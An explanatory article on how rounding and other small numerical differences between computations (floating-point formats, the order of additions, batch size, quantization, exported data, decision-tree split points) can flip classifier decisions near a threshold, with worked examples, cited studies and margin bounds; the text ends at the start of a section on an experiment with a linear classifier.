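# Threshold decisions under approximate arithmetic: how small numerical differences change a classifier's output

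## Scores, thresholds and rounded arithmetic

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. Email providers use classifiers to detect spam, banks to pick out suspicious card payments, hospitals to find patients at high risk of a complication, and online platforms to catch harmful posts. The program first computes a real number for the case, called the score, and then applies a short rule to turn the score into a decision.

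Computers calculate scores with rounded numbers. The rounding can differ when the same calculation runs on another processor, in another number format or in another order, so a classifier can produce slightly different scores for the same input. The difference is usually far too small to matter. But if a score is very close to the threshold, a difference in the seventh digit can be enough to send a message to the junk folder instead of the inbox.

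### From a score to a decision

The simplest rule compares the score with a fixed value, the threshold. A spam filter might score messages between 0 and 1 and remove everything that scores 0.8 or higher. Whoever runs the filter chooses the threshold. Lowering it to 0.6 would catch more spam but also remove more legitimate mail. Fraud alerts and medical risk scores often work the same way. The margin is the distance between the score and the threshold, so a message that scores 0.83 has a margin of 0.03.

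Classifiers with more than two classes usually compute one score for each class and pick the class with the highest score. Suppose a program that sorts news articles computes 4.1 for politics, 3.8 for business and 1.2 for sport. It files the article under politics, with a margin of 0.3, the gap between the two highest scores. Many such programs convert the scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to one. The conversion keeps the classes in the same order, so in exact arithmetic the program picks the same class whether it compares logits or probabilities.

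The decision boundary consists of the inputs whose exact score equals the threshold or whose two leading classes tie exactly. Borderline cases lie around this boundary, and their margin is no larger than the numerical differences that can occur. A numerical difference is the gap between two computed values of the same score for the same model and input.

A decision flips when it differs between two computations for the same input. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026), a study of text classifiers from Amazon, defines this formally. Let f(x; c) be the class with the highest score when the classifier processes input x under serving conditions c. Serving conditions are everything about the execution that can vary while the model and the input stay fixed, such as the number format, hardware, software and other requests that the server handles at the same time. The input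 x flips between conditions c₀ and c if f(x; c₀) ≠ f(x; c), and the flip rate is the share of inputs that flip. Computing the flip rate requires specifying the two conditions but not knowing the correct answers.

Decisions also change for reasons other than rounding. Retraining a model changes its weights (the stored numbers that determine its behaviour), and editing a message changes the input. Other causes are less obvious. Software often adds blank symbols to short texts so that all texts in a group have the same length, and in some models this shifts the position number attached to every real word. The model then receives a different input even though nobody has edited the text. Kasa and colleagues call this a structural change, as distinct from a numerical change, in which the classifier processes the same input differently.

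### Floating-point numbers

Computers store most real numbers in floating-point form, the binary counterpart of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, a fixed number of significant digits (the significand) and an exponent that places the point. *Taxonomy of Small Floating-Point Formats* (University of Washington PLSE, 2025) gives a toy example with five bits: one for the sign, two for the exponent and two for the fractional part of the significand. The number 2 is stored as 01000. From 1 up to 2, a format like this can hold only 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. From 2 up to 4, it can hold only 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, so a result of 2.7 is rounded to 2.5. The gaps double each time the exponent goes up by one, so the rounding error stays roughly proportional to the number.

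The usual measure of a format's precision is its unit roundoff, the largest relative error that a single rounding can cause. *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* (Higham, 2020) uses it to compare formats. In Higham's notation, a number in a format with t significant bits has the form ±m × 2^(e−t), where e is the exponent and m is a whole number, normally between 2^(t−1) and 2^t − 1. Rounding to the nearest such number moves a value by at most half the gap between neighbouring numbers. This is at most one part in 2^t of the value, so the unit roundoff is 2^(−t).

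Three formats matter most for classifiers. The long-established fp32 takes up 32 bits and has a 24-bit significand, one bit of which is implied rather than stored. Both fp16 and bf16 take up 16 bits but divide them differently between significand and exponent. Higham (2018) explains the trade-off in *Half Precision Arithmetic*. Converting from fp32 to bf16 keeps the exponent but cuts the significand from 24 bits to 8, so almost all very large and very small numbers stay within range but lose precision. The fp16 format has 11 significant bits but a much narrower range, so programmers may have to rescale their numbers before converting.

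The decimal digits in the following table are Higham's approximate figures. The last column shows 0.7, which has no exact binary form, rounded to the nearest number in each format.

| Format | Significant bits | Unit roundoff | Decimal digits | 0.7 after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 24 | 2^(−24), about 0.00000006 | 8 | 0.69999999 |
| fp16 | 11 | 2^(−11), about 0.0005 | 4 | 0.70019531 |
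| bf16 | 8 | 2^(−8), about 0.004 | 3 | 0.69921875 |

A spam filter that acts on every score of 0.7 or more should flag a message whose exact score is 0.7. If the software compares the rounded score with an exact threshold, it flags the message in fp16 but not in bf16 or fp32. Rounding the threshold to the same format as the score fixes this case but creates new errors. In bf16, every score between about 0.6973 and 0.7012 rounds to the same number, so a message with an exact score of 0.698 would also be flagged as spam.

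Rounding can also make different class scores equal. Between 8 and 16, bf16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so logits of 8.01 and 8.02 both round to 8. The output then depends on how the software breaks ties, for instance by taking the class that comes first in the list.

### The order of additions

So far each number was rounded once, but a neural network computes its scores by multiplying and adding many numbers, and the processor rounds repeatedly as it does so. Each basic operation returns the exact result multiplied by (1 + δ), where |δ| is at most the unit roundoff, as long as the result stays within the format's range. Since each operation works on the rounded results of earlier ones, the final score depends on which operations the computer used and in what order.

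In exact arithmetic, (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). This property is called associativity, and floating-point addition does not have it. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical computer that uses decimal instead of binary numbers and keeps only one significant digit. It can store the whole numbers up to 10 exactly, but between 10 and 100 it can store only multiples of ten. The computer must add 7, 4 and −5.

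If the computer evaluates 7 + 4 − 5 from left to right, it first gets 11, which it has to store as 10, and subtracting 5 leaves 5. If it starts with 4 − 5 instead, it gets −1, which it can store exactly, and adding that to 7 gives 6, the exact answer. In the first calculation, the intermediate result was too large for the format to store exactly and lost its last digit, an effect called swamping.

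Suppose the sum is a message's score, and a filter blocks every message that scores 6 or more. A filter that adds from the left computes 5 and delivers the message. A filter that adds the last two numbers first computes 6 and blocks it. Both filters have the same weights, input and threshold, and neither contains a programming error. With a threshold of 3, the two scores would still differ, but both filters would block the message.

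Real formats behave like this at a finer scale. If a computer adds 256, 1 and 1 from left to right and rounds every partial sum to bf16, the result is 256. Bf16 numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for halfway cases rounds it to 256 after each addition. Adding the two ones first gives 258. In fp16 and fp32 both orders give 258, and the order can change the result only with larger numbers or longer fractions.

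Programmers rarely choose the order of additions themselves. The order depends on the processor and on the routine that the software selects. Schlögl and colleagues ran the same image classifier on the same input across 75 hardware configurations and obtained up to 26 different outputs, though the label seldom changed.

### A vote share in Schleswig-Holstein

In the election for the state parliament of Schleswig-Holstein, Germany, on 5 April 1992, a rounding error made a party appear to meet a threshold it had missed. A party generally needed 5% of the valid votes to receive seats. *Rounding error changes Parliament makeup* (Weber-Wulff, 1992), written two days after the vote, reports that the Greens appeared to have exactly 5%, and the published results counted them in. After midnight someone discovered that their share was really 4.97%. The program that printed the percentages had rounded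 this up to one decimal place. According to Weber-Wulff, the software had been in use for years. When officials recalculated the seats without the Greens, the Social Democrats had a majority of one.

Statistisches Landesamt Schleswig-Holstein's *Landtagswahl in Schleswig-Holstein am 5. April 1992* (1992), the final result from the state's statistical office, lists 74,014 Green votes out of 1,487,909 valid ones, or 4.974%. The Greens were 382 votes short of 5%, as the office's monthly bulletin, *Statistische Monatshefte Schleswig-Holstein* (1992), also reports. The table of final results gives the Green share to two decimal places and every other party's share to one, with a footnote citing the 5% clause as the reason.

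The evidence for the printing error is Weber-Wulff's account, which does not fully match the final result. She wrote that the recalculation gave the Social Democrats one seat from their party list, but the official table shows that all 45 of their seats came from constituencies. She was right that they had a majority of one, with 45 of 89 seats. She wrote her report two days after the vote, well before the final count, which may explain the discrepancy.

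Here the vote share is the score and 5% is the threshold. The Greens' margin was about 0.026 percentage points, and rounding to one decimal place can change a figure by up to 0.05 points. With the same number of valid votes, any Green total from 73,652 to 74,395 would have appeared as 5.0% and still have fallen short of the threshold. Unlike in the toy filter, the count was exact and the error came from a single rounding for display just before people compared the number with the threshold, so checking the unrounded figure was enough to correct it.

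### Accuracy, repeatability and correct decisions

A score is accurate if it is close to the value exact arithmetic would give for the same model and input. It is repeatable if the computation returns the same value every time. Neither property guarantees a correct decision, which depends on whether the message was spam. People easily confuse accuracy, repeatability and correctness, perhaps because a computation that always gives the same answer looks trustworthy.

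The election software would have printed 5.0% for the Greens however often anyone ran it. The University of Utah's *Embarrassments due to rounding error* reports a larger repeatable error at the Vancouver Stock Exchange. The exchange started a new index at 1000.000 in about 1982 and updated it after every transaction. The program cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value, so every error lowered the index. After 22 months the index stood at 520, and a second run over the same transactions would have given the same result. Correct rounding would have given 1098.892.

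Schlögl and colleagues call a classifier's computation deterministic if it always gives the same output on one platform, and consistent if it gives the same output on all platforms. On 64 platforms without graphics processors, they saw no variation between runs, yet each model produced between 3 and 16 different outputs across the platforms. Repeating a test on a single computer would not have revealed these differences. Kasa and colleagues also got bit-identical logits whenever they repeated a computation under the same conditions, so they could attribute every change they measured to the condition they had altered.

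An accurate score can still lead to a wrong decision, because the model itself makes mistakes. Suppose the message with the exact score of 6 is a harmless newsletter. The filter with the accurate sum blocks it, and the filter that lost a digit delivers it, so the rounding error happens to correct the model's mistake. Such chance corrections occur regularly. If four out of five messages that score about 0.8 are spam and the threshold is 0.8, then when rounding pushes such messages into the inbox, it wrongly delivers four spam messages for every legitimate one it correctly delivers.

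Flips in opposite directions can cancel out in summary statistics. Kasa and colleagues note that operators commonly monitor classifiers by accuracy, the share of correct decisions, or the related measure F1, and that these totals do not depend on which cases flip. Suppose a filter sorts the same 1,000 messages on two machines, with 95% accuracy on the first. If five decisions change from right to wrong on the second and five from wrong to right, accuracy is still 95%, but ten messages end up in a different folder, a flip rate of 1%.

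## Where the numerical differences come from

Two computations of the same score differ when the computer rounds at different points or keeps a different number of digits. Some systems produce these differences between two runs on the same machine, while others do so only when someone moves the model to new hardware or converts it to another number format. The difference can be as small as a change in the sixteenth digit of a sum or large enough to move a score by more than 1.

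### Additions that finish in varying order

A graphics processor (GPU) speeds up a long sum by splitting it among many cores working in parallel. One way to combine their partial results is the atomic add, in which each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The hardware guarantees that every result is added, but it doesn't guarantee the order. If the one-digit computer from the earlier example adds 7, 4 and −5 this way, it gets 5 or 6, depending on which cores finish first. Results can therefore vary between runs even when the model, input, hardware and software stay the same.

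Reordering the terms of a single sum changes the result very little. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, added random numbers in a 64-bit format, shuffled them and added them again. The two sums differed by about 2 × 10^(−15) with 100 numbers and by up to about 4 × 10^(−13) with a million. On an ordinary processor, ten runs of the same parallel sum gave five different results, which agreed in their first 15 digits. When the program enforced a fixed order, all ten results were identical. The unit roundoff of fp32 is about 500 million times that of the 64-bit format, so reordering changes fp32 sums far more.

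Racing threads matter most in graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as scientific papers connected by citations. For each paper, the model sums information from all the papers linked to it. The number of links varies from paper to paper, and common software routines for computing these sums use atomic adds.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested such a network on 2,708 publications in seven classes. They kept the training fully repeatable and let only the order of additions vary when the model was in use. On average, 12% of the output values differed from the reference, by a few parts in a million. With a fixed order, none differed, but each run took 3.9 milliseconds instead of 2.2, which may be why the variable-order version remains in use. When the order also varied during training, all 1,000 models ended up with different weights, so the change was in the model itself rather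 than in how a computer executes it.

### Batch size and other users' requests

Racing threads are also a popular but mostly wrong explanation for why language models give varying answers to the same question, Horace He argued in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If the operator sets the temperature parameter to zero, the software always takes the token with the highest logit. Each step is then a classification with a very large number of classes. In practice, the same question often produces different answers at this setting, even though it should always produce the same one.

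Horace He multiplied the same two matrices of random bf16 numbers on a GPU a thousand times. The results were bit-for-bit identical, even though many cores had worked in parallel. According to He, a language model's computation from input to logits typically contains no atomic adds. Servers usually process enough data at once for each core to complete whole sums alone. When a sum has to be split between cores, the software can still combine the parts in a fixed order. For example, it can add 100 numbers in five groups of 20 and then add the five subtotals one after another.

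Avoiding atomic adds slows an ordinary sum little, if at all. In timings by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, the fastest method with atomic adds was 0.2% faster than the best fixed-order method on one GPU and about 4.5% faster on a second. On a third, a fixed-order method was the fastest.

According to He, batch size varies with traffic because a server groups requests that arrive at about the same time. The kernel, the routine that carries out an operation such as a matrix multiplication, adapts to that size. When the batch is large, every core has enough work to compute its own sums from start to finish. A small batch would leave many cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and combines the parts.

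If a kernel divides a result with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns into blocks of 128 by 128, the 64 blocks keep only 64 cores busy, too few to fill the GPU. Splitting the sums keeps more cores busy, but it changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. GPUs also have special instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers, and these may add in different orders internally. For a batch of one, the fastest kernels usually don't use these instructions.

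In a second test, He multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. In exact arithmetic, the other rows make no difference. On the GPU, the two results differed by up to 1,669.25. The test adds products of up to a million that largely cancel each other out. Without their signs, the products in each sum add up to about two billion, so the difference is less than a millionth of that total. Repeating either calculation reproduces its result exactly.

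A server can therefore be deterministic and still look random to a user. It would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but the user controls only one of those requests and cannot see the rest.

Thinking Machines Lab also asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different answers, the most common one 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". The model generates each token from the text so far, so the responses drift further apart once one token differs, which can't happen in a classifier that makes a single decision.

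When the team switched to kernels that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is the best evidence for He's explanation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by the developers of a widely used server program, reports a similar result for a smaller model. In 50 trials with varying batch sizes, one prompt produced three or four different outputs with the unmodified kernels and only one with the modified kernels. This confirmation is only partly independent because LMSYS built on He's kernels. Both groups tested open models on servers they controlled. He's broader claim, that varying load is the main reason nearly all language-model services give varying answers, is based on how such servers generally work, not on measurements of commercial services.

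LMSYS describes another way one user's request can affect the rounding of another's. To handle long texts, its server divides the work into chunks of at most 8,192 tokens. Suppose two texts of 6,000 tokens arrive together. The first chunk holds all of the first text and 2,192 tokens of the second. If the first text were shorter, the cut in the second text would come later. The position of the cut can change how the kernel groups the additions for the second text, even though that text is unchanged.

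The size of these differences depends heavily on the number format. When Kasa and colleagues changed only the batch size, class probabilities moved by less than 0.00001 in fp32. In bf16, the largest change was 56.7 percentage points.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, give a better idea of what is typical in bf16. They ran four language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of processor, three from Nvidia and one from Huawei. They put each test question through the model 50 times, together with other questions chosen at random. For the ten most likely tokens at each step, they recorded the range of each token's probability (highest minus lowest value) across these runs. They stopped comparing once the answers diverged, so that every comparison used the same preceding text.

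About 90% of the ranges were below 0.01%, and roughly 1% reached 5%. The small ranges mostly belonged to tokens with a probability near 0 or 1. The logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities, but converting them to probabilities shrinks changes near 0 or 1 more than changes in the middle. If there are only two possible tokens and the gap between their logits changes by 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by about 2.5 percentage points, while one of 99% moves by about 0.1. Fu and colleagues found larger variations in larger batches, but little difference between the processors. They also found that model size made little difference among versions of one model with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

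When Kasa and colleagues replaced the other texts in a batch but kept the batch size and padded length fixed, the target text's floating-point logits stayed identical to the last bit. This suggests that the content of the other requests doesn't affect the logits, though their number and length may. The random questions used by Fu and colleagues probably differed in length, which could explain the variation they saw at a fixed batch size.

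A text's position in the batch can also have a small effect. When Kasa and colleagues moved a text to another row of the batch, its logits changed by about 0.00001 because the GPU added numbers in an order that depended on the row. Thinking Machines Lab writes that most matrix multiplication libraries do not have this dependence, so it may be specific to certain kernels.

### Different processors and algorithms

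Moving a model to another processor can change its scores even when the batch size is fixed. The most detailed study of this is still Schlögl and colleagues' comparison of 75 hardware configurations, which held the weights, input and software version constant.

On ordinary processors, the main cause was vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. A processor with 256-bit registers can handle eight fp32 numbers at a time, and one with 512-bit registers can handle sixteen. The processor then computes a sum as eight or sixteen running subtotals and combines them at the end.

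With one more 1, the earlier bf16 sum has a result that depends on how the processor groups the additions. A processor that adds 256, 1, 1 and 1 one after another still gets 256. A processor that keeps two running subtotals adds the first and third numbers in one and the second and fourth in the other. The subtotals are 256 and 2, so the result is 258.

Schlögl and colleagues compared nine generations of Intel and AMD processors, all with two cores, and obtained five different outputs. They then searched all 169 features that the processors reported for ones that matched the pattern of outputs. The Intel processors fell into groups according to their vector instructions. For example, those with 256-bit instructions gave one output, and most of those with 512-bit instructions gave another. Several features always occurred together, so the team could not attribute a difference to any single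 instruction. The two AMD generations may also have differed from Intel's because of broader differences in design.

The number of cores also mattered. The processors produced five different outputs when using two cores, four when using four, and three when using sixteen. Dividing the work among more cores leaves less for each one, and below a certain amount the widest vector instructions no longer apply, so newer and older processors add in the same order. Two servers with the same model of processor can therefore produce different scores if one has more cores.

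GPUs behaved less predictably. Each of the eleven GPU systems could be identified from its output alone, and 39 of 99 outputs were not repeatable on the same system. The cause was convolution, an operation that slides a small grid of weights across an image. Several algorithms for it are equivalent in exact arithmetic but round differently. Just before processing the first image, the software times each algorithm once on random data and keeps the fastest. Other activity on the machine can affect the timing, so the software may choose a different algorithm the next time the program starts.

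Schlögl and colleagues started the program 33 times on a P100 GPU with the same model and image. The software selected six different sequences of algorithms, which led to four different outputs. Two other GPUs used the same algorithms for the first 15 convolutions. They used different algorithms for the 16th, but these happened to round identically, and the results differed only in the last three convolutions. Once the team controlled the choice of algorithm and the other causes they had found, every output was repeatable. They concluded that racing threads did not contribute to the differences, which agrees with He's argument about language models.

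These findings come from image classifiers run on a 2021 version of the software. The counts will not carry over to current systems, but the mechanisms are general. The test also held the software version constant, although a new version can include new kernels that add numbers in a different order.

### Conversion between fp32, fp16 and bf16

Operators often convert a model from fp32 to a 16-bit format to save memory and time. The conversion rounds the weights, and the processor then rounds intermediate results more coarsely too. The results can therefore differ even when the text, hardware and batch stay the same. Unlike a change in traffic, a conversion has the same effect every time.

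Rounding only the final score moves a score between 2 and 4 by at most 0.008 in bf16, 0.001 in fp16 and 0.0000001 in fp32. Rounding the weights and intermediate results adds further error, so these figures are a lower limit for what to expect. When Kasa and colleagues converted text classifiers from fp32 to bf16, one score moved by 0.56, about 70 times the maximum error from rounding a score of that size once in bf16.

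That score came from a generative classifier, which estimates, for each class, how probable the whole text would be if it belonged to that class. It adds one term per token, so errors can accumulate. If each term is off by at most ε, the score of a text with L tokens can be off by up to L × ε. In a related test, the team cut the same 256 film reviews to different lengths and compared the logits from a batch of 1 with those from a batch of 32. In bf16, the largest difference grew from 0.41 at 32 tokens to 1.53 at 256 tokens. In fp32, it stayed around 0.0001 at every length.

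A coarser format can produce less variety between machines. Schlögl and colleagues ran one image classifier on a selection of processors and counted nine different outputs in fp32, but only three in fp16 and four in a 64-bit format. Numbers in fp16 are so far apart that many small differences vanish when the processor rounds. The differences that survive are larger, because they must be at least as big as the gap between neighbouring fp16 numbers. The processors that shared an output also followed no obvious pattern. One AMD model produced all three fp16 outputs, depending on its number of cores.

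Weights converted from fp32 to the 64-bit format fill less than half of the available digits. The remaining digits leave room for exact intermediate results, so the order of additions affects the result less often.

### Integers with a scale taken from the batch

Quantization replaces floating-point numbers with small integers. In a common 8-bit scheme, the software stores each value as a whole number between −127 and 127 and multiplies it by a scale factor to recover the approximate value. The scale factor has to be large enough for the biggest value to fit. An operator can fix it in advance, using sample data, or let the software recompute it for every batch.

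If the software recomputes the scale for each batch, other people's requests can change it. Suppose the largest value in a batch is 2.54. The scale is then 2.54 / 127 = 0.02, and an intermediate value of 0.54 from one user's text becomes the integer 27, which stands for exactly 0.54. If the batch also includes another user's text that produces a value of 12.7, the scale rises to 0.1, and 0.54 becomes the integer 5, which stands for 0.5. The first user's text and the model have not changed, but one of the numbers used to compute the score is about 7% smaller.

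Kasa and colleagues measured this effect on a CPU. They replaced the other texts in a batch while keeping its size and padded length fixed. In batches of 256, one text's score moved by up to 1.3, and some labels changed. In floating-point arithmetic, the same replacement had left every bit unchanged. With a fixed scale, the other texts no longer affected the score. For a text processed alone, replacing the fixed scale with a recomputed one still moved a score by up to 0.84.

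Addition is less of a problem with integers than in floating-point formats. Adding whole numbers is exact as long as the total fits into the available bits, so the order of the additions doesn't change the result. In the integer version, moving a text to another row of the batch left its logits identical.

### Rounding when data are exported

Some numerical differences arise before the classifier runs. Organisations often export measurements from one program and load them into another, and the exported file may hold fewer digits than the original. This changes the model's input rather than its execution, but it is easy to overlook because the exported data appears to match the original.

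Alzhrani (2026), in *Serialization-Induced Prediction Drift*, measured the effect on a dataset of 569 breast tumours, each described by 30 numbers. A logistic regression classifier labels each tumour malignant or benign by comparing a probability with a threshold of 0.5. Alzhrani saved the numbers in fp32 and as text with six, three or one decimal places, then compared the results with the 64-bit originals.

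| Stored form | Values changed | Mean change per value | Largest change | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 6 decimals | 3.5% | 0.00000000008 | 0.0000003 | 0% |
| Text, 3 decimals | 61.1% | 0.00016 | 0.0005 | 0% |
| Text, 1 decimal | 88.0% | 0.021 | 0.05 | 3.5% |
| fp32 | 95.5% | 0.0000008 | 0.000024 | 0% |

The number of altered values is a poor guide to the risk that labels will change. Conversion to fp32 altered almost every value but changed no labels, because each change was so small. Rounding to one decimal place makes larger changes. A measurement that varies between 0.06 and 0.14, for example, becomes 0.1 for every patient and no longer carries any information.

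The 3.5% corresponds to three changed labels in a test set of about 85 tumours. Accuracy also fell by 3.5 percentage points, so all three labels went from right to wrong. Alzhrani retrained the model on the rounded data for these figures, so the changes reflect both rounded inputs and new weights.

### Split points in decision trees

Decision trees are especially sensitive to such differences because they compare input values directly with thresholds, called split points. A tree might first test whether a patient is older than 60, then whether blood pressure exceeds 140, and so on until it reaches a prediction. Many popular programs combine hundreds of trees, and in any one of them, a case that lands on the wrong side of a split follows a different path from there on.

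A typical problem arises when the software that trains a model uses 32-bit numbers and the software that applies it uses 64-bit numbers. The documentation of tidymodels, a collection of R packages, gives an example from a model built with the program Cubist. The training data contain the value 6.226 for a variable called rm. The nearest 32-bit number is about 6.2259998, so Cubist stores that as the split point. One rule applies if rm is greater than the split point, and the other if it is less than or equal to it.

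Suppose a new case has rm = 6.226. Cubist converts this value to fp32 and gets 6.2259998, which equals the split point, so the case goes to the "less than or equal" side. A database that has imported the same rules but uses 64-bit numbers keeps the value as 6.226, which is greater than 6.2259998, so the case goes to the other side. The two systems apply different rules to the same case because of a difference of less than 0.0000002.

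The direction of rounding determines whether the problem occurs. The value 6.3 rounds up in fp32, to about 6.3000002. If this were the split point, both systems would send a case with 6.3 to the "less than or equal" side. If the rule uses "less than" instead, the pattern reverses, and values that round up cause the disagreement.

Inputs land exactly on a split point more often than the tiny gap suggests, because split points often come from values in the training data and many kinds of data repeat the same values. tidymodels gives ages in whole years and prices in cents as examples, and warns that applying a model to its own training data also makes exact hits more likely. Precise physical measurements seldom land on a split point. Whole numbers of moderate size, such as ages, are exact in fp32, so they cause trouble mainly when the software first rescales them.

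ONNX is a format for transferring models between programs. *Issues when switching to float*, a page in its documentation, shows how rescaling inputs can make a model's predictions differ after transfer. The example, deliberately built to fail, rounds the inputs to whole numbers, rescales them and passes them to a tree that predicts a quantity rather than a class. The original program, scikit-learn, rescales with 64-bit numbers and converts the result to 32 bits for the tree, while the transferred version uses 32-bit numbers throughout. The two versions' predictions differed by as much as 191, and one prediction was off by more than four times its own size. When both versions used the same number types at each step, the largest difference fell to 0.00002.

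For a smooth formula, a small error in the input causes a small error in the output, so 32-bit numbers are usually accurate enough for ONNX's converters. A decision tree's output jumps at each split point, so a small input error can cause a large output error. A mismatch between number types can also be hard to find. *Float, double with ONNX* (2019) describes how a developer discovered only by reading the source code that scikit-learn compared 32-bit inputs with 64-bit split points, while the ONNX format used the same type for both.

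ONNX's *Discrepencies with StandardScaler* describes a conversion that replaces x / y with x × (1 / y), which can change the result because of rounding. In three-digit decimal arithmetic, 3 / 3 is exactly 1, but 1 / 3 rounds to 0.333, and 3 × 0.333 is 0.999. A decision tree that tests whether the value is at least 1 sends these two results down different branches.

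## Why a comparison with a threshold is fragile

An error in the seventh digit of one score barely changes the average of a thousand scores. But when a program compares that score with a threshold, the error either has no effect or reverses the decision.

A spam filter that removes every message scoring 0.8 or higher and delivers the rest is a step function of the score. Its output jumps from "deliver" to "remove" at 0.8 and is constant on either side. Suppose a message has an exact score of 0.83, a margin of 0.03 above the threshold. With an error of 0.02, the computed score is 0.81 or 0.85, and the filter removes the message either way. It also removes the message if the error is 0.04 upward. But a downward error of 0.04 gives 0.79, and the filter delivers the message, just as it would with a score of 0.1.

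### How large the margin has to be

Let s be the exact score, ŝ the computed score and t the threshold, and suppose the error |ŝ − s| is at most e. If |s − t| > e, the computed decision must match the exact one, because both scores lie on the same side of the threshold. If s > t + e, then ŝ ≥ s − e > t, and if s < t − e, then ŝ ≤ s + e < t.

The exact score is usually unknown, but the condition also works with the computed one. If |ŝ − t| > e, the exact score must be on the same side of the threshold as ŝ. Predicting a second machine's output takes a larger margin, because the two machines' errors can have opposite signs. Suppose e is 0.01 and the first machine computes 0.815. The exact score is then at least 0.805, so removing the message is the right output for this model. But if the exact score is 0.805, a second machine could compute 0.795 and deliver the message. The two machines are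 guaranteed to agree only if the first machine's score is more than 2e from the threshold.

A case that fails the condition does not necessarily flip. Its actual error may be smaller than e or point away from the threshold.

When a classifier picks the highest of several scores, and each score can be off by at most e, the gap between the top two must exceed 2e to guarantee that the choice stays the same. Kasa and colleagues prove this for logits. The leading logit can fall by at most e and any other can rise by at most e, so a gap of more than 2e cannot close. In the earlier news example, politics had a logit of 4.1 and business 3.8. With errors of up to 0.1, politics stays ahead, by 4.0 to 3.9 at worst. With errors of up to 0.2, business can win by 4.0 to 3.9. With errors of up to 0.15, the two can tie at 3.95, so a gap of exactly 2e is not enough.

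This condition is sometimes too cautious. If all logits rise by 0.2, the decision stays the same even with a gap of 0.3, which is smaller than the 0.4 required by 2e. Kasa and colleagues therefore give a sharper version, which replaces 2e with the difference between the largest and smallest change. If the three logits rise by 0.20, 0.18 and 0.19, a gap of more than 0.02 is enough to keep the decision the same.

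*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) proves a related condition while studying images altered by blur, noise or rotation. A label can flip only if the gap is at most √2 times the Euclidean length of the change in the logits (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The proof uses only the logits before and after the change, so it also covers rounding. If just one logit moves by 0.1, the label cannot flip when the gap is above about 0.14, compared with 0.2 under the 2e rule. But if 1,000 logits all move by up to 0.1, the Euclidean condition can require a gap of about 4.5, while the 2e rule still requires only 0.2.

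### The condition for probabilities

Kasa and colleagues also state the condition for probabilities. They use the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% on one machine and 44%, 35% and 21% on another. The differences are 6, 5 and 1 percentage points, so the total variation is 6 points.

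Probabilities add up to 100%, so whatever one class loses, the others gain. No class can therefore gain or lose more than the total variation. The gap between the leading class and a competitor can shrink by at most twice that amount, so the label cannot flip if the gap is larger. In the example, the gap is 20 points and twice the total variation is 12, so the label stays the same.

In a test on film reviews, all 375 label changes caused by reduced precision had gaps no larger than twice the total variation. Kasa and colleagues describe this as a consistency check, since the proof rules out any other result. The condition is also hard to use in advance, because measuring the total variation requires running both computations, and by then it is easier to compare the two labels directly.

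A threshold decision can change even when the most likely class stays the same. If the probability of spam falls from 92% to 88%, spam is still the most likely class, but a filter with a 90% threshold changes its decision. Since no single probability moves by more than the total variation, the decision cannot change if the probability is farther from the threshold than the total variation.

### An upper limit for the error

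Applying these conditions requires a value for e. Many classifiers compute a score by multiplying n inputs by n weights and adding the products. Let u be the unit roundoff. The computer rounds each product once, and each product then passes through at most n − 1 additions, each with its own rounding. Every product therefore picks up at most n factors of the form (1 + δ), where |δ| is at most u. If nu is less than 1 and no number leaves the format's range, this gives

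|ŝ − s| ≤ nu / (1 − nu) × (|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + … + |wₙxₙ|).

The limit holds for any order of additions, because no product goes through more than n − 1 of them. It depends on the sum of the products' absolute values. If two products are 5 and −5, they cancel in the score, but both still count towards the possible error.

Suppose a score is the sum of 1,000 products whose sizes add up to 10. If the products are added one after another in fp32, the error is at most about 0.0006, so it cannot move a message that scores 0.83 below a threshold of 0.8. Adding the products in pairs, then the results in pairs and so on, puts each product through only 10 additions and lowers the limit to about 0.000007. In fp16, with the products added one after another, the limit is about 9.5, nearly as large as the total of their sizes. In bf16, nu is greater than 1 and the formula gives no limit. This is one reason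 software often multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds the products in a more precise format.

These are worst cases. Real errors are usually much smaller because some roundings go up and others down. The formula also covers only a single sum, whereas a neural network has many layers, and later layers can enlarge an error made in an earlier one. Kasa and colleagues derive a limit for this case. Suppose every layer adds a new error of 0.001 and can at most double any difference it receives. After three layers the limit is 0.004 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.007. After 30 layers it exceeds a million, too large to be a useful guarantee. Later layers can also shrink errors, so the actual difference may be tiny.

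### An experiment with a linear classifier

In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) tested how far from the decision boundary an input can be and still change class when the additions are reordered. Their classifier multiplies 1,000 input values by 1,000 weights, adds the products and checks whether the sum is at least 0. They started with inputs on the boundary, where the exact sum is 0, and moved them away in steps of 10^(−12).

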